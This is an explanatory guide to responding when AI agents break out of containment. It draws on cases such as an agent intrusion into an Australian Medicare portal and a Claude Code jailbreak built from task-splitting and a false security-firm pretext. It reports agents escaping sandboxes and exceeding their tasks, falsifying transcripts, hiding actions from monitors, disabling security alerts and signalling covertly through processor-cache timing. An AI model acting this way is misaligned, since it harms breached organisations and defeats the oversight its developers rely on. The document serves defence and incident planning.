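Companies can compare stolen credentials without sending them to each other. Each runs its list through a hash function, which turns any text into a fixed-length fingerprint, and they exchange the fingerprints. The same token always produces the same fingerprint, but recovering a long random token from its fingerprint is impractical. Short passwords are less safe to share this way, because an attacker can hash guesses and compare the results. Hostnames and account names need less protection, so a responder can read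 them out over the phone.

AI developers already have some arrangements for sharing information. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, that covers exploitable flaws, unauthorised access to advanced models and dangerous capabilities. The institute found it unclear how the agreement is used. The agreement also does little for victims outside the group, and most victims will be outside it.

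### Closing accounts during an investigation

In September 2025, Anthropic dealt with such an intrusion as the provider of the model. According to its report, published that November, a group it believes was sponsored by the Chinese government used Claude Code to attack about thirty organisations and got into a small number of them. The operators split the work into innocent-looking tasks and told the model it was helping a legitimate security firm with defensive testing. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign.

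Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September and investigated for ten days, during which it closed accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Closing each account immediately, instead of watching until it had found them all, risked warning the operators, who could open new accounts or switch to another company's model. But it also interrupted at least some of the attacks sooner, and was probably the better choice because an agent was doing most of the work. Anthropic hasn't published when it closed each account or told each victim, so outsiders can't calculate how much harm was done during the ten days.

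Unlike a victim, a model provider may be able to identify an attacker's targets from the prompts and tool results in its logs. It can then warn organisations that haven't noticed the intrusion. This warning matters as much as closing the attacker's account, because closing the account doesn't invalidate stolen passwords or remove hidden programs from those organisations' systems.

The public learned of the campaign about two months after Anthropic detected it. Anthropic's report left out the addresses and file fingerprints that other defenders could have searched for, and some security researchers criticised the omission. Anthropic may have given such details to victims and governments privately, but organisations it hadn't identified as targets would have had little to check their logs against.

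### The Medicare portal

OpenAI was much slower to notify the Australian government. In June 2026, one of its internal agents, asked to research medical spending, tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency that runs the national health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the response from almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the government tabled in parliament on November 23. The break-in happened between 4 and 5 a.m. on June 19 in eastern Australia, when it was still June 18 in the United States.

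| Stage | Length | Who could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in to OpenAI's internal record of it (by August 12) | Up to 54 days | OpenAI |
| Internal record to email (September 10) | 29 days or more | OpenAI |
| Email to first reading (September 11) | 35.5 hours | Services Australia, or OpenAI by telephone |
| First reading to portal offline (September 15) | Just over 4 days | Services Australia |

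OpenAI was responsible for about 83 of the 89 days. For the first 54, it had not detected the case, which it found only when it reviewed billions of old runs after the Hugging Face incident. The next 29 came from a procedural failure, in which its security team knew what the agent had done but nobody told the agency that owned the server.

The agent had found a way to run instructions on the server without an account or password. OpenAI said the agent had read parts of program files and settings and written a small test file, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. Services Australia rated the impact as low. The greater danger during those 29 days was that someone else could find and use the flaw, which only Services Australia could fix.

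At 2:42 a.m., OpenAI emailed a report of a "security vulnerability" to an inbox for tips from the public. Staff found the email in a daily sweep the next afternoon, a Friday, began to validate the report on Monday and confirmed the flaw on Tuesday. The agency's executives then discussed what taking the portal offline would disrupt, and agreed to do it. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and the country's AI Safety Institute heard about the flaw on September 19, nine days after the email.

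Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on October 6 that the delay arose because the company wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He now thought it "better to inform even with partial information", and he agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports his explanation that staff chose the inbox because they saw the matter as technical and looked for technical counterparts.

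Kwon described a new practice of notifying victims at once and working out the details with them. He said OpenAI had told the New South Wales government about another intrusion within 48 hours, which is some evidence of the practice. He credited real-time monitoring, so the case reflects faster detection as well as a faster decision to notify. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI is now reviewing tests back to November 2025. By the hearing it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide.

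Some early notices will be wrong, and each recipient has to check. Services Australia needed penetration testers (people who attack a system with its owner's permission) and overnight work by its analysts to confirm this one. But spending a few days checking a mistaken notice is better than leaving a flaw open for weeks because the notice came late. OpenAI also had the agent's records, so on the first day it could have told the agency exactly which request to look for.

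The government released 18 recommendations from a rapid review on November 10 and accepted them all, but it hasn't published the review. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the third, that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" for misaligned behaviour and intrusions by agents, among other things. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that this creates no duty and sets no start date. The government plans a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify it "rapidly", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, but it hasn't defined "rapidly".

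### Legal deadlines for reporting

Four sets of rules elsewhere already set deadlines for reporting incidents. NIS2, the European Union's cybersecurity directive, covers organisations in important sectors such as energy, health and cloud computing, mainly as victims. The other three apply to AI developers. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but providers can use it to show that they meet the AI Act's binding duty to report serious incidents without undue delay. SB 53 is California's law on the most advanced AI models, and the RAISE Act is New York's.

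| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | What starts the clock | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | Covered organisations, to a national authority or response team | Awareness of a significant incident | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notification in 72 hours, final report a month after that |
| EU code of practice | Providers of the most capable models, to the EU's AI Office | Awareness that their model was involved | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
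| SB 53 | Frontier developers, to California's Office of Emergency Services | Discovery of a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if death or serious injury is imminent |
| RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | Frontier developers, to a New York state office | Learning of a critical safety incident | 72 hours |

Counting from August 12, the deadline for a first report under each of these rules would have passed before OpenAI emailed Services Australia. Even the 15 days allowed by SB 53 would have run out on August 27. But the Medicare case probably wouldn't have triggered the American laws. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. New York's amended act largely follows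 that definition.

One category in California's definition doesn't require deaths or injuries. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Lawyers could argue that the July agents qualified because some falsified their transcripts, or that they didn't because they were in a hacking test at the time. Responders shouldn't have to settle that question during an incident, so the company's lawyers should write down beforehand which kinds of incident they would report under each law.

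All three AI rules require the developer to report to a public authority, but none requires it to tell the organisation whose systems its agent broke into. A developer could meet every reporting deadline while the victim's server stayed open to intrusion, unless the authority warned the victim.

The start of a reporting deadline matters as much as its length. If the deadline runs from when a company concludes that an incident occurred, the company can postpone it by continuing to investigate, as Kwon said OpenAI had done voluntarily. NIS2 handles this better by requiring an early warning first and the analysis later. The warning needs to state little more than that something significant has happened, whether someone may have caused it unlawfully and whether it may affect other countries. Companies could tell victims in the same two steps, whatever the law requires.

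Fear of punishment could discourage companies from reporting breaches, especially those the victim would never have found. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Australia expects to give companies that report promptly some protection from penalties. That seems sensible, provided the protection rewards only prompt reporting and doesn't excuse the intrusion itself.

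### Why victims may not break into the attacker's systems

In most countries, a victim who breaks into the attacking machine to shut the agent down commits a crime, even if the agent is still running and its operator doesn't answer. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and Britain's Computer Misuse Act prohibit unauthorised access to a computer, with no exception for people whose own systems are under attack. The Budapest Convention on cybercrime commits its members to similar laws. The Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, a bill reintroduced in the US Congress in 2019, would have let victims access computers outside their own networks to identify an intruder under certain conditions, but it didn't pass.

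The July attack shows a practical reason for the prohibition. If Hugging Face's staff had traced the attack and broken into the machine it came from, they would have entered an application belonging to Modal's customer, whose only fault was leaving it unsecured. They could have destroyed that customer's work or evidence of the attack, and OpenAI's runs would have continued.

The same limit applies to credentials that an intruder leaves behind. The agents got into the Organization 1 account with a password from a public archive of leaked text. A responder who found that password and logged in to see what the agents had stored would probably have committed an offence too, since the account belonged to someone else. The limit does not cover reading files that the agents had made public or asking Organization 1 to preserve the account.

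On their own systems, victims can still plant decoy credentials, feed the agent false data or delete its files. The agents' control script at Hugging Face read its instructions from a dataset on the company's own website, so the company could block that dataset. For machines elsewhere, the victim can ask the host or owner to act, or go to the police, who can get a warrant. But someone has to make a formal complaint. HeadTopics reports that the Australian Federal Police hadn't opened an investigation into the Medicare case because nobody had formally reported a crime. Telling a government security agency evidently didn't count as a formal report.

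### What contracts and contact lists should settle

A company usually has contracts with its model providers, hosting companies and main suppliers. It can use them to agree on these points before an incident:

- a telephone number that someone with authority to pause an agent or suspend a machine answers at any hour
- how soon each side must tell the other about suspected access to its systems, counted from the first suspicion
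- which indicators they may exchange without new approval, such as hostnames, account names and hashes of tokens
- how long each side keeps logs, and a duty to preserve them on request
- who may speak publicly, and what happens if one side isn't ready

Services Australia's security chief wanted OpenAI to agree not to announce the breach without mutual consent, after the minister's staff had learned from news reports that OpenAI publishes some incidents within six business days. A contract can require advance notice of an announcement, but it shouldn't let either side delay a warning to other possible victims.

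A hosting company may have good reason not to identify a customer, but it can still suspend the customer's machine, save the disk and pass on a message. The contract should require those steps even if a confidentiality clause rules out disclosure.

An attacker could also misuse requests to stop someone else's agent by posing as a victim to have a competitor's service shut down. The recipient should call back on a number already on the list, then pause the agent rather than delete anything. If it can't verify the caller, it can still check its own logs for the reported activity and act on what it finds.

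Contracts can't cover a victim the operator has never dealt with. Services Australia, for example, had no reason to expect a call from an AI company about its statistics portal. Every organisation with a public website can therefore publish an emergency contact that its on-call responder answers, separate from the inbox for ordinary bug reports. Many already list an address for security reports in a small file called security.txt, and could add an emergency number there. AI developers need an equally visible number for people who think an agent is attacking them. Developers could also send all test traffic through network addresses registered in their own names, though in July this wouldn't have identified the agents that worked through other people's services.

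The first notice should be short enough to send before anyone understands the case. For the Medicare portal, OpenAI could have sent something like this in August:

> An AI agent that we operate ran commands on your Medicare statistics server without permission on June 18, between 18:00 and 19:00 UTC. We have no sign that it is still active, but others may still be able to exploit the flaw it used. We have attached the request it sent. We don't yet know everything it read. Our on-call responder can explain the flaw at any hour. Please confirm that this message is genuine by calling the number on our website.

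The recipient needs a rule for acting on such a message before confirming it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Defending against AI enabled cyber attacks* advises boards to accept occasional brief outages of internet-facing services for urgent repairs, and to make a named executive accountable for the risks from AI. A board that has done both can also authorise its on-call responder to take a low-risk site offline for a few hours after one credible report. At Services Australia, that would have allowed someone to close the portal on Friday, September 11, instead of the following Tuesday.

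## Restarting after containment and rehearsing the rules

Restarting an agent needs a stricter rule than stopping it. Responders may have only minutes to decide on a stop, but they usually have days to decide whether to lift it. A short pause that turns out to be needless does little harm, but restarting on weak evidence puts the agent back within reach of whatever it attacked.

### What OpenAI knew on July 7

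OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7, 2026, two days after it opened the incident, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC. By then its responders had rebuilt Artifactory and closed the flaw that gave the agents administrator access. The responders had reported the flaw to JFrog, Artifactory's maker, on July 6.

OpenAI had not worked out why agents in a hacking test sought control of Artifactory, a server that supplied software packages. OpenAI says that it also did not yet understand the wider implications of the message board and the internet access. A restart checklist should therefore have required staff to establish what the agents were trying to get and what would stop them from trying another way. After a restart, the agents would face the same unsolved tasks and could still reach Artifactory.

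The responders could probably have found out how agents were reaching the internet. OpenAI preserved the old server's storage when it took the server offline, so the agents' messages may still have been readable, and agents tended to write down their reasons plainly. Reading a few dozen transcripts wouldn't have revealed every route out, but it might well have shown that agents were using Artifactory.

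The three requests for outside addresses that failed on July 6 may have been another clue. OpenAI doesn't say who sent them. They could have come from its own responders testing the rebuilt server. If agents sent them, at least one agent was still looking for a way out while the cyber evaluations were off.

| Question before a restart | Position on July 7 | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Have responders closed the route the agents used? | Yes, for administrator access | A failed attempt to repeat the attack |
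| What were the agents trying to get? | The incident's leaders didn't know | Transcripts and messages between agents |
| Could they get it another way? | Yes, through other flaws in Artifactory | An attack on the rebuilt system from inside a sandbox |
| Would anyone be alerted? | Apparently not, since the next alert came on July 19 | A harmless test signal |
| Can responders stop every copy at once? | Probably not | A live test of the stop command |

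### Who approves a restart, and on what evidence

The team that wants the work resumed should not answer these questions alone. Every day of delay holds up its work, while the harm from a bad restart may fall on someone else, as it did on Hugging Face. A security team deciding alone would be biased towards keeping the research paused, because it loses little from the pause and people will blame it for a second intrusion. Security and safety staff can approve a restart together at the owner's request, if the rule also sets them a deadline. Containment stays in place until someone decides. If the staff haven't decided within five working days, for example, the request could go to an executive responsible for both the research and its risks.

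The evidence approvers need depends on how the intrusion happened. Kennedy (2026), in *Agentic containment escapes*, distinguishes OpenAI's case from incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google, where models had internet access by mistake. After a mistake of that kind, the most important check is to have a small program inside the sandbox try to reach a known outside address before each run. If it succeeds, the run doesn't start. OpenAI's sandboxes might well have passed that check on July 7, because they had no direct internet access. If someone hijacked the agent with planted text, the approvers need to know whether it can still open that text. If the agent belonged to an outsider, they need proof that the stolen credentials no longer work before they reconnect the affected machines.

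A restart can also be partial. After July, OpenAI approved each type of work separately and set conditions on the environment, network access, prompts, monitoring and review. It kept ExploitGym off and did not automatically clear lower-risk cyber evaluations. In August it was also holding back its largest planned training run while it used smaller runs to check how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked.

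Small trials are a sensible first stage, but they can easily miss a rare escape. Suppose 1 agent in 1,000 would find a way out. The chance that a trial of n agents shows no escape is 0.999ⁿ:

| Agents in the trial | Chance of seeing no escape |
|---|---|
| 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 3,000 | 5% |

The experiments that OpenAI started on July 8 launched tens of thousands of agents. At the same invented rate, 20,000 agents would produce about 20 escapes, and even one escape could lead to more if that agent tells the others. A trial of 100 agents with no escapes is therefore poor evidence that a full restart is safe. Agents instructed to break out provide better evidence because each one tests the boundary.

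Approvers can also ask whether the agents' behaviour has changed. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often models attack systems outside their task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, running the models with the instructions and surrounding software that customers get could reduce the rate to less than a hundredth of its earlier level. Even so, a hundredth of the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face would be seven. The result also may not carry over to tests that deliberately leave out those protections to measure a model's full ability.

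In a separate case, OpenAI paused internal use of a model built for long tasks. To test whether to resume use, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. Any organisation that keeps its transcripts can do the same. It should set some incidents aside for testing while it designs the safeguards, because a monitor built from known failures will naturally do well on them.

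### How the September pause ended

OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days. The company had said it would resume training only when it was confident of additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again as AI developed (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). The condition for resuming left OpenAI to judge its own evidence. OpenAI resumed training and internal use of its frontier models on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

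This time OpenAI had teams of its agents attack its containment before restarting. They found misconfigured services and unknown flaws in open-source components, which they used to escape from sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI addestra l'AI senza Internet dopo le evasioni degli agenti* describes an experiment in which two agents communicated without a network connection or a shared file. One removed chosen data from the processor's cache, a small, fast memory, and the other measured how long the data took to reload. The pattern of slow and fast reloads encoded the message. OpenAI has since updated its monitoring to look for this technique.

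An ordinary check that all software was up to date would have missed one of the flaws, which was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. A machine running the latest release was therefore still vulnerable.

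OpenAI also blocked internet access during training and gave the agents an offline imitation of the web, with its own search index, copied pages and a message board. Anthropic had moved to offline training earlier in October, according to TecnoAndroid. Offline training leaves agents fewer routes out, but it probably doesn't reduce their reasons for looking for one. The agent that reached an outside chatbot in September already had a stored copy of the web, and it looked further when its searches failed.

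In a statement quoted by The Tribune, OpenAI said the tests found no easy way for agents to get online without the monitors noticing. A difficult route, or one that the monitors would notice, could still exist. The restart therefore depended on the monitors working and on someone stopping the agent quickly.

Outside evaluators have since raised doubts about the monitors. On October 22, METR and Redwood Research reported that their pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. Two days after the restart, an agent doing internal coding work switched off some of OpenAI's security alerts, a problem that a search for routes to the internet could easily miss.

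The October restart was still much better supported than the one in July, because OpenAI had looked for other routes and repaired those it found. Its main weakness was that OpenAI assessed the evidence itself while also wanting the work to resume. Letting an outside team repeat a sample of the attacks before the restart would have reduced that problem.

### Four kinds of rehearsal

A discussion exercise is the easiest rehearsal to run. The people who would respond meet and say what they would do as a facilitator describes an incident step by step. The exercise shows whether the rules contradict each other and whether people know what they are authorized to do, but it doesn't test whether they would wake up to an alert or whether the stop command works.

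An unannounced weekend page tests how a responder handles those first minutes. The page should concern a dummy agent that the responder can actually pause. It should require the responder to record a decision, since acknowledging a page is much easier than deciding what to do. Nobody should reveal that it is a drill until the decision is recorded, or people may learn to ask whether an alert is real before acting on it. These drills interrupt staff's sleep, so one per quarter for each team is probably enough, with time off afterwards.

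The organisation can use harmless test signals to check whether its detection works. A dummy agent might use a decoy credential, read a planted file outside its task or try to reach a blocked address. To make the test more realistic, the agent could also imitate signs of AI-driven attacks listed by the Cloud Security Alliance, including many actions at once and pointless repetition. OpenAI is adding automated programs that regularly probe its controls in this way. The organisation should vary the signals, because a rule tuned to one planted file may not detect anything else.

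The fourth rehearsal is a live test of whether one command stops every copy. For example, a team could start 50 dummy agents on different machines and with different model versions, order a stop, and use network and server logs to check whether each one stopped. At least one agent should start a background program before the stop, because that program may keep running after the agent ends. The test should also cover the automatic stop, which failed at OpenAI in September.

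OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central stop control of the same name that the company has since built. Each research job gets an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room that the number is still valid before it answers. Within 35 seconds of a stop order, the job stops receiving output from the model. At the pace of July 11, the busiest day of the Hugging Face intrusion, agents could take about three more actions in that time. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the research program may keep running, but without a model to direct it.

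This design suggests three further tests:

- Switch off the control itself. OpenAI says that all the models it covers should then stop answering, which is safe for research but would be a serious outage for a hospital's agent.
- Start a copy of the model outside the control and time how long the organisation takes to find it. Clubic's *OpenAI dévoile Control Room pour surveiller ses tests d’IA* reports that OpenAI searches for such copies continuously.
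- Try to restart a stopped experiment under a new number. CIOL reports that each job involving agents needs an approved safety case, a written argument that the work is safe enough to run. A stop should suspend that approval too, or a researcher could register the same experiment again.

A supplier that says it has tested its incident plan may mean any of these rehearsals. Customers should ask which kind it held, when, and how long the stop took.

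### A two-hour exercise

This discussion exercise uses the severity ladder and the sample grant of authority described earlier. It needs an on-call responder, a backup, a security lead, a safety lead and someone from the research team. The facilitator plays everyone else and never says who is behind the activity.

| Time | Event | Decision expected |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | A coding agent reads a customer table that its task doesn't mention | Let it run and compare its actions with its task (level 1) |
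| 0:10 | The same account reads keys for four services | Pause the agent and every run that shares its credential or task, without asking (level 2) |
| 0:20 | The research lead says that this is an authorised test and asks for it to resume | Keep the pause, because nobody authorised the test to use those keys |
| 0:35 | Someone uses one of the keys from an outside address | Revoke all four keys, end open sessions and block outside connections |
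| 0:50 | The agent that updates customers' servers stops sending records, and the on-call responder is unreachable | The backup blocks new updates but lets the current one finish |
| 1:05 | Logs confirm a new administrator account on a service that customers use | Move to level 4, bring in senior management and call the service's business owner |
| 1:20 | The business owner still hasn't answered | The security lead orders the shutdown |
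| 1:30 | The agent's files contain another company's password | Telephone that company now and say what is still unknown |
| 1:40 | Engineers have rebuilt the service, and research asks to restart the agent | Refuse until security and safety have answers to the five restart questions |
| 1:50 | The exercise ends | Each person names one decision that the rules left unclear |

The event at 0:20 is probably the most useful, because it repeats the mistake of June 27, when OpenAI's staff explained an alert and let the run continue. A confident colleague with a deadline should play the research lead.

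In about half of these exercises, the facilitator should reveal at the end that the coding agent was harmless. The pause at 0:10 was still correct, and participants need practice hearing that from their managers. The facilitator should also sometimes change the order of events so that the team doesn't memorise the answers.

### What to measure

Organisations can use the same measurements for drills and real incidents, but should report the two separately.

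| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Detection, interpretation, authorisation and execution time | Median and 95th percentile for each, and for the total | Leaving out pages that nobody answered |
| Pages answered | Pages with a recorded decision by the deadline, divided by all pages | Counting an acknowledgement as a decision |
| Unnecessary stops | Stops of agents that reviewers later found harmless, divided by all stops | Treating a low share as good in itself |
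| Activity after a stop | Commands, logins and connections by the agent, its copies, its programs or its credentials | Checking only the agent that set off the alert |

Half of the cases take less time than the median, and 95% take less than the 95th percentile. The 95th percentile matters more here, because a single slow response, such as one over a weekend, can give an intruder enough time. It also takes a lot of data to estimate. With 10 drills, there is only a 40% chance that the slowest one reaches the true 95th percentile (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Raising that chance to 95% takes 59 drills. Small teams should therefore also publish their slowest case and investigate it individually. They also need to measure the total response time directly, because adding the four medians or the four 95th percentiles doesn't generally give the median or 95th percentile of the total.

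Leaving out unanswered pages can make the median response time look much too short. Suppose responders answered four of seven weekend pages, after 6, 9, 12 and 20 minutes, and never answered the other three. The median is 10.5 minutes for the four answered pages, but 20 minutes for all seven if the unanswered pages are counted as the longest waits.

No single target works for the share of stops that are unnecessary. In the severity ladder's example, about 49 of every 50 pauses triggered by one pair of signals interrupted a harmless agent, and the rule was still worthwhile. If the share of unnecessary stops suddenly drops, the alerts may have improved, or responders may have started waiting for more proof. Managers can tell which by checking whether interpretation time rose in the same months.

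OpenAI's 35-second figure covers only part of execution, because it is measured from when someone orders a stop. CIOL notes that the company hasn't published how often it has used Control Room to stop something, or how many of those stops followed false alerts. According to Clubic, no independent organisation has published a check of the system.

Activity after a stop needs checking more than once, for example after a minute, an hour, a day and a week. OpenAI's July 5 containment would probably have passed a check the next day, when the requests for outside addresses failed, but it would have failed a check by July 8.
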